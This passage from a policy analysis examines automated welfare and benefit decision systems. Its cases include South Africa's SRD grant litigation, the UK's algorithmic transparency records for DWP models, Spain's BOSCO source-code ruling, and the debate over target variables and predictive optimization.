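Trade secrecy was also an issue in Idaho, which later considered an assessment tool whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see its manual. The state asked the court for permission to follow that policy. A federal magistrate judge refused, holding that keeping the manual from people even during an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to a press release from the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

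### South Africa's relief grant

Whether a loan counts as income has become a constitutional question in South Africa. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. About 8 million people now receive the grant, which pays R370 (roughly US$23) a month, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Applicants must apply online and have an income of no more than R624 a month.

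The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) first checked applicants against government databases. May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, reports that some tax information was 18 months old, and that a SASSA manager, Brenton van Vrede, admitted many people had wrongly lost out. The agency then turned to the banks. Every month it sends them a file of names, and they report whether all the money that entered each person's account adds up to more than R624.

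Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother from near Amanzimtoti, had received the grant since March 2021. In January 2023 SASSA refused her because the bank check had found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

Van Vrede thought there was little chance of error because the program only sums deposits. He was probably right about the arithmetic, and R1,000 did arrive in Sibya's account. The mistake was to treat the deposit as evidence that she could support herself. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives other examples, such as short-term loans and money received on someone else's behalf. J-PAL's *Targeting South Africa's Social Relief of Distress Grant* notes that savings clubs cause the same problem. If ten neighbours each pay in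 R100 a month and take turns to collect the R1,000, each will fail the check once every ten months without having gained anything.

The explanation let Sibya see the error, but the appeal rules gave her almost no way to use what she knew. Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, and could submit only evidence that SASSA had received with the original application. The application form had no place for supporting documents, and an applicant whose mother died after she applied could not have sent the funeral bill with it.

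The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the South African government to court in 2023. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court decided the case, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), on 23 January 2025.

| Issue | Government's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "income" | Covers occasional payments and charity | Money received regularly from work, business or investments |
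| Meaning of "financial support" | Covers loans and substantial gifts | Money received regularly that benefits the person and that they have a legal right to receive |
| Bank checks | The most reliable proof of someone's means | Regulation invalid |
| Database checks | Useful, though both sides accepted that the data were unreliable | Regulation invalid |
| New evidence in appeals | Conceded that the appeal was too narrow | Appellants may submit it |
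| Online-only applications | Quick, and a protection against fraud | Invalid, because people must also be able to apply at SASSA's offices |
| Questions on the form about gifts and other help | Relevant to need | Lawful |

Twala agreed that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud and waste. But he concluded that the government was using these checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which the Treasury denied. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on, yet it had budgeted for 10.5 million. SASSA itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala also thought a wider appeal would not fix the system on its own, because applicants would still wait too long for a decision.

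The Treasury argued that ignoring loans and substantial gifts would cost up to R60 billion a year. Twala found such estimates speculative and held that the state could not save money by excluding people who qualified. The government's argument about fairness is stronger. Under Twala's definitions, a man whose brother chooses to send him R5,000 every month would seem to qualify, because he has no legal right to the money. A narrower rule that ignored loans, one-off payments and money held for others would have protected Sibya without making this man eligible.

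The government's appeal suspended the order, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for SASSA argued that replacing the automated process for about 15 million people with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, replied that the order to accept applications in person would only add an option for the minority who cannot apply online. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices.

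*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the state also maintained that it gives rejected applicants reasons and that they can then correct their details in the relevant database. This may help someone whom a database wrongly lists as employed, but it would not have helped Sibya, whose bank record was accurate. The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside group that the court allowed to take part, argued that automated decisions about people's survival require individual reasons that people can understand.

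Brickhill told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called "a massive red flag". The figure does not show how many of the refusals are wrong, because most appellants may have had too much income to qualify. But the government cannot use it as evidence that its checks are accurate either, because a tribunal that cannot look at new evidence would reject nearly everyone, however many of them had been wrongly refused.

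Other estimates suggest that many people are missing out on the grant. Researchers told the government in 2021 that the databases might be causing it to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, although that estimate predates the bank check becoming decisive in 2022. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* that about half of the target population does not receive the grant. They work for the institute that brought the case, and their figure includes everyone the grant fails to reach, not just people whom SASSA wrongly refused.

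Damons reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not given its judgment by 25 November 2026. The government has since extended the grant to March 2028. The Institute for Economic Justice's *Draft amendments to the Social Relief of Distress grant regulations* (2026), a submission from March, listed the ban on new evidence as an unresolved problem, even though the government had conceded the point in court. SASSA has also contracted six banks to check recipients of other grants every six months, including those for children, disabled people and pensioners, as May found. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push SASSA into expanding the checks.

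### Explanations that do not match the decision

Critics point out that an explanation can be clear and still be false. According to the Austrian court that referred CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information showing very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. She could tell something was wrong because the two were obviously inconsistent. If the firm had sent a false but plausible reason, she would probably have believed it.

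Even an honest agency can give people the wrong reasons for a decision. To explain a complicated predictive model, it may use a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model reaches the same result in 95% of 20,000 refusals, it will get the result wrong for 1,000 people, and it may give the wrong reasons to some of the others. Software that generates text adds another risk, because it can write a fluent justification unrelated to how the agency reached the decision.

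Supporters can answer that European law already requires an explanation of what the organisation actually did, and that somebody with access to the system can test that explanation. Counterfactuals are particularly easy to test. If the agency says the claimant would have qualified without the transfer of 150, an auditor can remove the transfer and run the case again, though the claimant cannot. An expert in CK's case proposed giving CK the formula and a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule over the year around her own, so that she could compare them. The Court of Justice instead left it to courts and regulators to examine material that includes trade secrets or other people's data. That is reasonable, but it means the right to an explanation depends on institutions that are willing and able to check the explanation.

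### Helping people to cheat

An agency that explains its decisions in detail may also help people evade its checks. Suppose a fraud model flags claims made within 30 days of a change of address. If the agency reveals this, a dishonest claimant will wait until day 31.

This is a good reason for an agency to keep secret some details of how it selects cases for investigation. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the grounds for a refusal, which should rest on evidence that the person does not qualify. If the score is the agency's only grounds, secrecy mainly protects the agency from having to admit this.

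The law usually makes income limits public anyway, and people can already avoid a bank check by asking relatives for cash. Brickhill argued that counting every deposit gives people a perverse incentive to go hungry instead of accepting help. Twala's definition of income could be abused in another way, since an employer could label wages as a loan, so SASSA would sometimes have to ask for evidence. The Institute for Economic Justice suggests relying on applicants' own declarations and auditing a random sample. This would leave most people alone but catch only some false declarations.

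### Who has to correct the mistake

The most serious objection is that explanation and appeal rely on the people affected to get mistakes corrected, and those people may be poor, ill or unable to read the notice. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 60% of them understand the letter, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency will correct 240 decisions and leave 760 people without money they are owed. Those 760 will probably include many of the people who need the money most. Experiments could measure how many people understand such letters, but no wording will help someone who cannot get online to appeal.

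Twala called it absurd to expect grant applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. An agency can take over much of that work by questioning applicants before it refuses them. It could tell the woman with the loan that a transfer of 150 appears to put her over the limit, ask what it was for, and keep her claim open until she answers or an official has tried to call her. It can also search for similar cases whenever someone wins an appeal. If it accepts that one sister's loan was not income, it should reopen other refusals that depended on a loan, whether or not the applicants complained.

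Collective lawsuits can also protect people who never appeal. In Idaho, 16 people sued on behalf of everyone in the programme, and the court's order restored budgets for participants who had taken no action. But litigation is slow. A 2016 settlement required a new system for setting budgets. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still has not introduced a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert working under its authority, to speed things up.

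## The case for publishing how systems work

A person who appeals knows her own case but cannot see what happened in everyone else's. Supporters of publication want agencies to disclose how their systems work and what results they produce, so that outsiders can look for faults across all cases. They don't expect most affected people to study this information. In research for the UK's scheme, members of the public wanted specialists to scrutinise it on their behalf, according to the Open Government Partnership. These specialists would be journalists, lawyers, researchers, campaigners and officials in other agencies.

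Suppose a fraud model screens 10,000 claims, 2,000 from foreign nationals and 8,000 from citizens. It flags 200 claims in the first group and 400 in the second, so a foreign national is twice as likely to face a check. None of the 600 people flagged could discover this from their own letters. The rates alone would not prove the model unfair. If 30% of the flagged claims in each group turned out to be fraudulent, the model might be flagging foreign nationals more often because a larger share of their claims was fraudulent. If the figure was 30% for citizens but only 10% for foreign nationals, 180 of the 200 foreign nationals checked would have made claims that were not fraudulent. An outsider needs both the referral rates and the outcomes for each group to tell these situations apart.

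Having to publish may also improve systems that nobody outside the agency examines, because the team has to write down what the software is for and who is responsible for it. For this reason, the UK government's guidance recommends completing the paperwork even when an agency cannot release any of it.

### The UK's transparency standard

The UK has a public algorithm register that lists the automated systems agencies use and describes what each is for and how it works. Agencies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in November 2021 and made mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The team that runs the register counted 59 records in May 2025, all but six of them from the previous 12 months (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*,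 2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 in April 2026.

The duty covers departments and those arm's-length bodies that serve the public. Councils can publish records voluntarily. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect them. Scoring and sorting cases can count as significant influence, even if an official makes the final decision. The context matters more than the technology. Software that converts handwriting to text needs a record if it reads benefit applications, since it might misread some people's writing and cost them money, but not if it reads old papers for an archive.

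The template has two tiers. The first is a summary of a few sentences for the general public, and the second gives details for people such as journalists and campaigners. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that a team that already has the facts can write a record in three to five hours.

The guidance gives the example of an imaginary council that uses software to allocate school places. The council's record lists the software's objectives in order, starting with giving children the schools they prefer, then keeping journeys short, then keeping siblings together. A parent who thinks siblings should come before journey times could read this and object. The council also explains how it tests for bias by sex and religion, and counts the allocations that officials override and the appeals that succeed.

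### A record for a fraud model

The real records are often less informative. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a predictive model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. The record for this system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared on 16 December 2025.

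| Part of the template | What the agency should provide | What DWP provided |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Name, short description, contact address | Name and description, no contact address |
| Responsibility | The team, the senior person responsible, any supplier | A team and a post, no outside supplier |
| Rationale | Purpose, benefits, earlier process, alternatives | The aim of focusing checks on the riskiest requests, and a claim that the model is about three times better than random selection |
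| Role in decisions | How officials use the output, how often, with what training and appeals | An official reviews each flagged request; ordinary appeals apply; frequency withheld |
| Tool and model | Design, inputs, outputs, performance | A probability of fraud based on claim characteristics; design withheld |
| Data | Sources, quantity, quality, sensitive attributes | Universal Credit data and a link about sensitive attributes; nearly everything else withheld |
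| Risks | Impact assessments, risks and precautions | A link to a fairness assessment and a finding of "minimal concerns" |

DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's name and version number. For each one, it cited section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement.

The record does describe one good precaution. Officials receive the flagged requests mixed with randomly chosen ones, and DWP does not tell them the score or that a model selected the case. This should make a high score less likely to influence how they read the evidence. The random requests also give the department a fair sample to compare with the model's choices.

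The record is much vaguer about the objective. DWP wants to stop fraud without obstructing honest claimants, and the model computes the probability that a request is fraudulent. But the record describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". A reader cannot tell whether an "outcome" is a proven fraud or an official's decision to refuse. If it is a decision to refuse, the model may repeat officials' mistakes. DWP also judges the model by what officials decide, so a wrongly refused request could count as a success.

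"Three times better" means little without the fraud rate among randomly chosen requests. If that rate was 2%, about 6% of flagged requests would be fraudulent, and 94 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. If it was 20%, only 40 of every 100 would be honest. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If a similar share of the random requests was fraudulent, more than three-quarters of the people flagged had done nothing wrong. The rate among random requests could be higher, because the estimate covers only money lost after all the checks. DWP could settle the matter by publishing that rate.

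DWP states that a human always makes the decision, but it also compares delays for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically". Apparently, a human decision is guaranteed only for people flagged by the model or another check. Flagged people whose requests are then approved by officials wait a median of one day longer. That may be acceptable for most of them, but the median does not show how long the unluckiest wait for the help they requested with their bills.

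In the record, DWP also gives a flattering account of the model's benefits, writing that it contributed to more than halving the fraud problem. In a letter to MPs, reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The official attributed a much larger effect to improvements in the department's controls as a whole. Parliament seems to have obtained more information about the benefits than the register provides, and DWP sent its Public Accounts Committee a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

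### A more open record

DWP can write a better record when fraud is not involved. Its *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025, describes a model that scans the messages claimants send to their case managers and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. The software looks for certain words and phrases, multiplies each by a weight, and flags the message if the resulting probability is above a threshold. Case managers can add or remove flags, and still answer the other messages as usual.

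In 2024 the model flagged 79.7% of urgent messages (its recall), and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision). About 1% of the messages used to build the model were urgent. If the same share of the 2 million messages it now processes each month is urgent, there are 20,000 urgent messages a month. The model would catch 15,940 of these and miss 4,060, while also flagging about 88,000 messages that were not urgent. A lower threshold would catch more emergencies but give staff more false alarms to read. DWP does not disclose the threshold or the list of words, but an outsider can use the two published percentages to question the balance it chose between missed emergencies and false alarms.

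The record also shows a weakness in the data. Staff had labelled messages as urgent only if they contained particular keywords, so a message that described a crisis in other words may have entered the data as non-urgent, and the model may have learned to treat such messages as non-urgent too. If DWP used the same kind of labels to measure recall, 79.7% is probably too high. A charity that works with suicidal people could tell the department which phrases its keywords miss. No single claimant could have found this fault, because someone whose message went unanswered for a day would not know that software had ranked it.

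Journalists read these records. Four days after this one appeared, the trade website PublicTechnology ran a story about it, *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Records also let outsiders check what ministers say. In a 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the government described the Advances model as DWP's only machine learning model "deployed at scale in live service". But the journal model also uses machine learning, and DWP's record gives performance figures for it from 2024. The answer may have been meant to cover only fraud detection, which was its subject, but an MP could reasonably ask the government to clarify.

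### Registers in Catalonia, the Netherlands and Canada

The Catalan consortium AOC, which provides digital services to local governments, wants each service to have a report on its own home page as well as on the public body's transparency portal. This is sensible, because in the UK a claimant would have to know that the register exists and search it. A new version of AOC's template, dated 29 October 2026, has a short, plain layer for citizens and a longer one that documents the legal, technical and organisational details so that others can verify them.

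The Catalan template starts with the problem the agency wants to solve and the purpose of the system, then covers the people it may affect, its data, its limits and the human supervision. Agencies also state what risks remain after the precautions and where someone can complain. AOC is adding a question to its risk assessment method about how the agency knows that its precautions work. An agency would then need evidence, such as test results, measured errors or a log of incidents, and could no longer just state that a human supervises the system. DWP's assurance that a human reviews each flagged request would not meet this standard.

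AOC also reports on software that does not use AI. It covered a system that follows fixed steps to automate energy poverty reports, because the subject is sensitive and the results can directly affect people. Spanish rules already require public bodies to list their automated administrative actions, whether or not they use AI, and to describe how each one works. But AOC has published only four reports since 2023, three of them about chatbots and identity checks, so its template has had little testing on difficult cases.

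Larger registers tend to have shorter entries. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and it now has more than a thousand entries, many from municipalities. Canada opened a federal AI register in November 2025 with about 400 systems. Its brief entries cover far more systems than the longer impact assessments that departments publish under the federal directive. A lawyer can learn from a short entry that a system exists and whom to ask about it, which is often the hardest thing to find out, but a short entry would not have revealed the problem with DWP's keywords.

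### Source code and the BOSCO judgment

A record is the agency's own description of its software, and it may not match what the software does. Some supporters therefore want agencies to publish source code, the instructions that programmers write. The leading case is in Spain, where a program called BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, found that BOSCO denied the discount to some people who were entitled to it, including some widowed pensioners. Civio asked for the code in 2018, but the government refused, and the lower courts upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property and security.

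Spain's Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour on 11 September 2025. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that is especially important when software decides who receives social benefits. The court held that people must be able to check that such a program follows the law, and that this can sometimes require access to its code. It found that intellectual property did not outweigh that interest, particularly since the state owned the program and it served a public function. The court accepted that releasing code can carry a security risk, but thought that careful design could reduce the risk and that outside scrutiny could help find weaknesses.

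The judgment requires courts to weigh such interests and does not make every government program's code public. It is also most useful for rules-based systems such as BOSCO, whose code contains all the rules. Anyone able to read Robodebt's code could have found the step that averaged people's income. With a predictive model, the code may reveal little unless the agency also releases the weights calculated from past cases. Those cases are usually private. An agency could instead let researchers submit invented claims and see which ones the model flags, though a fraudster could also learn from this with enough attempts.

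### Fraud, security and trade secrets

Preventing fraud is the most serious reason for secrecy. DWP once had no plans to publish details of how its models for advances worked, according to an old ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. It later analysed the Advances model for fairness but withheld the results because publication might "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department found minimal concerns of discrimination, but decided to retrain the model, partly because this could reduce the disparities it had measured. These details are useful to the public, and it is hard to see how they help anyone obtain an advance dishonestly.

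The danger depends on which facts the agency releases.

| Information | Use to someone planning fraud | Use to an outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as fraud in the past cases | Very little | Seeing whether the model learned from proof or from suspicion |
| Share of flagged requests that officials refuse | Very little | Estimating how many honest people face a check |
| Referral and refusal rates by age or nationality | Some, for a gang choosing among stolen identities | Finding groups that the model wrongly singles out |
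| Facts the model uses | Considerable, if people can fake them | Finding stand-ins for race or disability |
| Weights and threshold | Considerable | Working out exactly who gets flagged |

DWP has a good case for withholding what is in the last row and parts of the fourth, but almost none for withholding the first two rows. Under the government's own policy, departments should give a broad description where a precise one would be risky, for example by naming the type of data instead of each source, but DWP left whole fields blank. A version number might help an attacker who knew of a flaw in a commercial product, but DWP did not use an outside supplier for this model.

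According to the UK guidance, cybersecurity is unlikely to justify leaving out more than a few technical details. The guidance describes obscurity as a weak defence, and warns that if publishing the facts in a record would put a tool at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. The Spanish court's reasoning was similar. But publishing code is riskier than filling in a template, and an agency may need time to repair old software before publishing its code.

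Trade secrets matter when a company supplies the system. The UK template asks only for general information, which suppliers often publish themselves. Government policy is that companies selling tools that affect the public should be comfortable with this disclosure, and that departments should tell them so when inviting bids. A department that raises it only after signing the contract will have much less bargaining power. None of this applies to the Advances model, which DWP runs without a supplier.

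Another option is to show the secret details to an inspector. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into complaints that the Advances model might discriminate by nationality. The IMA reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP had shown it classified information, including during a visit, and that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA took no further action.

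This kind of inspection can cover details that no agency would publish, but the public has to take the result on trust. The IMA could not explain what it saw. Leaving nationality out of a model does not guarantee equal treatment, because another factor, such as a short work history in the UK, may stand in for it. The IMA also considered the published fairness assessment, so it may have had a good answer to this. If outsiders had referral and outcome rates for each group, they could judge for themselves, and the inspector could concentrate on the weights and the threshold.

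### Missing and late records

A register's completeness depends on what agencies report. UK departments identify their own tools, and by the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing records for all the tools departments had identified by March 2025. A system that a department overlooked or judged out of scope would not have counted against the target. The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* noted that many high-risk systems known to British campaigners were still missing from the register, even after some improvement.

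Delay is also a problem. DWP published its first record in February 2025, a year after the duty began. In January, a member of the public had asked for a list of the tools it planned to register. The department refused, arguing that it wanted to choose when to publish, that early disclosure might mislead people, and that the government had recently changed. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) rejected these arguments in September. The requester wanted only the names of the tools, some of them were already in use, and DWP had no date for publishing the rest. The regulator ordered DWP to release the list within 30 days. DWP published its record for the Advances model in December, at least 20 months after it began using the model on claimants. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* estimates that the model profiled about a million people in one year.

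The next case is a model that helps DWP choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing it, that staff would make all the decisions, and that researchers feared it could disadvantage some claimants. The register's rules cover tools that score or sort cases, starting at the pilot stage, so the model should have a record before DWP adopts it fully. But *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires a department only to publish a record or show how it plans to publish one, so DWP could comply for now with just a plan. A record would be most useful during the test, while DWP can still easily change the target variable or the threshold.

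On 9 October, about six weeks before that report, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were for groups protected by equality law. Outsiders would need these figures to judge whether a model is fair. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This can be true while a model sends requests for advances to officials or picks claims for review, because DWP does not class either as a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to produce bank statements may not notice the difference.

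Legal duties do not guarantee better registers elsewhere. US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the current administration's minimal standards. A regulator that could compare an agency's contracts with its inventory would find some of the gaps. The UK's information regulator acted on the Department for Work and Pensions' list only because someone complained.

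Publication also doesn't give anyone the power to change a system. In July 2025 an MP asked whether any of DWP's algorithms were subject to independent oversight. The minister's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025), began with the department's commitment to publishing records, then mentioned the information regulator, the National Audit Office and Parliament, which can at least ask questions that DWP has to answer. A campaigner who reads that a model's target variable is badly chosen can write an article or perhaps find a claimant willing to sue, but the department can leave the model as it is if it is satisfied with its objective.

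## The case for letting the public set the objective, or refuse the system

Some critics think the people who depend on a service, or pay for it, should help decide what the agency's software is meant to achieve, and should be able to turn the software down. Green's scheme also lets the public approve or reject a system, but only after the agency has decided what the system is for. Publishing a statement of purpose likewise informs outsiders after the agency has made that decision.

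### Whom to review first

Suppose a benefits agency wants to pay people correctly and has four claims waiting. Its model estimates, as well as anyone could, the chance that each claim contains an error and how large the error would be.

| Claimant | Possible error | Chance | Amount | Chance × amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overpaid | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| B | Overpaid | 60% | 300 | 180 |
| C | Underpaid | 50% | 1,500 | 750 |
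| D | Overpaid | 90% | 100 | 90 |

An agency that wants to recover money should start with A, whose review brings in 400 on average. If it wants to find as many errors as possible, it should start with D, whose claim is almost certainly wrong. If it wants to correct the most misallocated money, it should start with C, who may be owed 1,500. All three goals are reasonable readings of "pay people correctly". If the agency has time for two reviews, the average results are as follows.

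| Objective | Claims reviewed | Errors found | Misallocated money corrected | Effect on the budget | People checked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover money | A and B | 0.8 | 580 | +580 | 1.2 |
| Find the most errors | D and B | 1.5 | 270 | +270 | 0.5 |
| Correct the most misallocated money | C and A | 0.7 | 1,150 | −350 | 1.3 |

The estimates are already as good as they can be, so a better model would not help the agency choose between these rows. A finance ministry would probably dislike the last row because it costs money. Claimants who have done nothing wrong might prefer the middle row, which disturbs the fewest of them, but C would then go without whatever she is owed. Whoever picks the target variable divides benefits and burdens between taxpayers and different kinds of claimant, much as a legislature does when it sets the benefit rate.

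An agency can also make this choice without noticing. If it builds the model from records of past overpayments, C will never get a high score for being underpaid, because the model has no examples of underpayment to learn from.

The threshold depends on a similar judgement. Let *p* be the chance that a claim contains an error, which statisticians can estimate. Let *m* be the harm of missing the error and *h* the harm of checking someone needlessly, both of which are value judgements. Leaving aside the size of each error, a review does more good than harm when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or when *p* is above *h* / (*h* + *m*). An agency that thinks a needless check is half as bad as a missed error should therefore set its threshold at 33% and review B, C and D. If it thinks a needless check is twice as bad, it should raise the threshold to 67% and review only D.

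Few agencies write these weights down. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, describes an exception, a tool that the police in Durham, England, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous" errors, in which the tool favours releasing someone who goes on to reoffend violently, than to "cautious" ones, in which it favours holding someone who would not have reoffended. As a result, it makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. People in Durham might well disagree about the right ratio, but they can debate it because it has been stated. Manley recommends stating and justifying such weights even when they are equal.

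### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target variable comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used commercial software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex illnesses. They wanted to find the patients who needed help most, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

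Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a care-management programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more, because unequal access to care meant less was spent on treating them. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

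The software predicted cost well by some measures, so the hospital could have tested its accuracy for years without finding the fault. Finding it required someone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Choosing cost as the target variable was a mistake only because the programme was meant to serve the sickest patients. An insurer that mainly wanted to reduce its spending could have defended the same choice. Experts can improve measurement without a public vote, and researchers did find this problem, but they cannot settle by measurement which of these aims a health system ought to have.

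### Policies that depend on vagueness

Politicians often avoid such questions on purpose. Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* that machine learning needs explicit objectives, and that stating them may expose trade-offs that policy had kept implicit. In *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings, the economist Diane Coyle writes that policies tend to emerge as compromises between people with different goals. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation, for example, can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Similarly, during the pandemic a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it most wanted to save jobs or to get its money back. To have software select the firms, it would have to decide, even if it chose to weight the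 two equally.

When exams were cancelled in 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. It wanted to prevent grade inflation, but it had not stated this aim publicly beforehand. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's results in earlier years, which marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools the adjustment. Coyle thinks that if the government had stated its aim, statisticians might have warned it that holding every school to its past results would be unjust to some individual pupils. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

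Some scholars welcome the pressure to make objectives explicit. A legislature could require a bail algorithm to predict reoffending while releasing equal proportions of different groups, and everyone could see what the legislature had required. Coyle is more doubtful. She writes that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and that openness about objectives will not resolve a conflict between people who already distrust the police or the welfare office. She would repair the institutions before automating their decisions.

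Her worry is reasonable, but an agency can't keep its goal vague once it automates the choice of which cases to review. Two parties might agree to pay for more benefit reviews, one hoping to catch overpayments and the other to help people like C, and human reviewers would probably do some of each. If the agency then builds a model with one target variable, one party no longer gets what it agreed to, perhaps without knowing it. The agency could preserve the compromise by choosing half the reviews with one target and half with another. Somebody would still have to propose and defend that split, and supporters of public participation think this should not be left to a data team.

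They add that statisticians have no special authority on how much hardship a needless check may cause. Timing matters too, because a target variable is easy to change before anyone has built the model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, on a study of what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the technology. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems. Opinions given in a survey may soften or harden once people have heard the details.

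### The argument for refusing prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to reject a class of systems unless their developers can justify them. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The term excludes rules-based systems like Robodebt. A fraud model that learns from investigators' past conclusions fits the definition only loosely, because it partly imitates earlier judgements, but most of the objections still apply.

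Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 potential examples. They studied eight that were in use and had serious consequences, including tools that predict reoffending, child maltreatment, school dropout and suicide risk, and tested each against seven objections. The examples below show what the objections could mean for a benefits office.

| Objection | Example |
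|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A model correctly predicts that a claimant will miss appointments, but a bus pass would help more than a sanction |
| The target variable differs from the aim | Cost stands in for need |
| The data come from different people or circumstances | A model built on people whom the agency investigated scores everyone who applies |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model cannot foresee a divorce or a lost job |
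| Unequal performance between groups has no purely technical cure | Equalising one kind of error between men and women makes another kind less equal |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff must explain and re-examine scores that were meant to save their time |
| People adapt to the system | Claimants stop reporting a change of address once they hear that it raises their score |

A 2020 study described by Manley supports the fourth objection. In it, 160 teams of scientists used a rich dataset to predict how children's lives would turn out. Even the best models were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

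Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for each objection in all eight cases. They expect new systems to have the same faults because the objections arise from the way developers build such models. They argue that a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim, since the public has accepted it on that basis. Critics have so far had to prove that each system does harm, but Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to answer 27 questions before using a system.

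They would still allow some uses, such as a travel agency predicting who is about to book a holiday, because little depends on the prediction. They demand more of a system when a government runs it, people cannot avoid it, its consequences are severe and it imposes burdens. A model that selects benefit claimants for investigation meets all four conditions. As alternatives, they suggest simple rules that people can debate, reforms that make the resource less scarce, and partial lotteries among those who qualify. Checking claims at random would be one such lottery. It would spread the burden evenly but find fewer errors than a good model.

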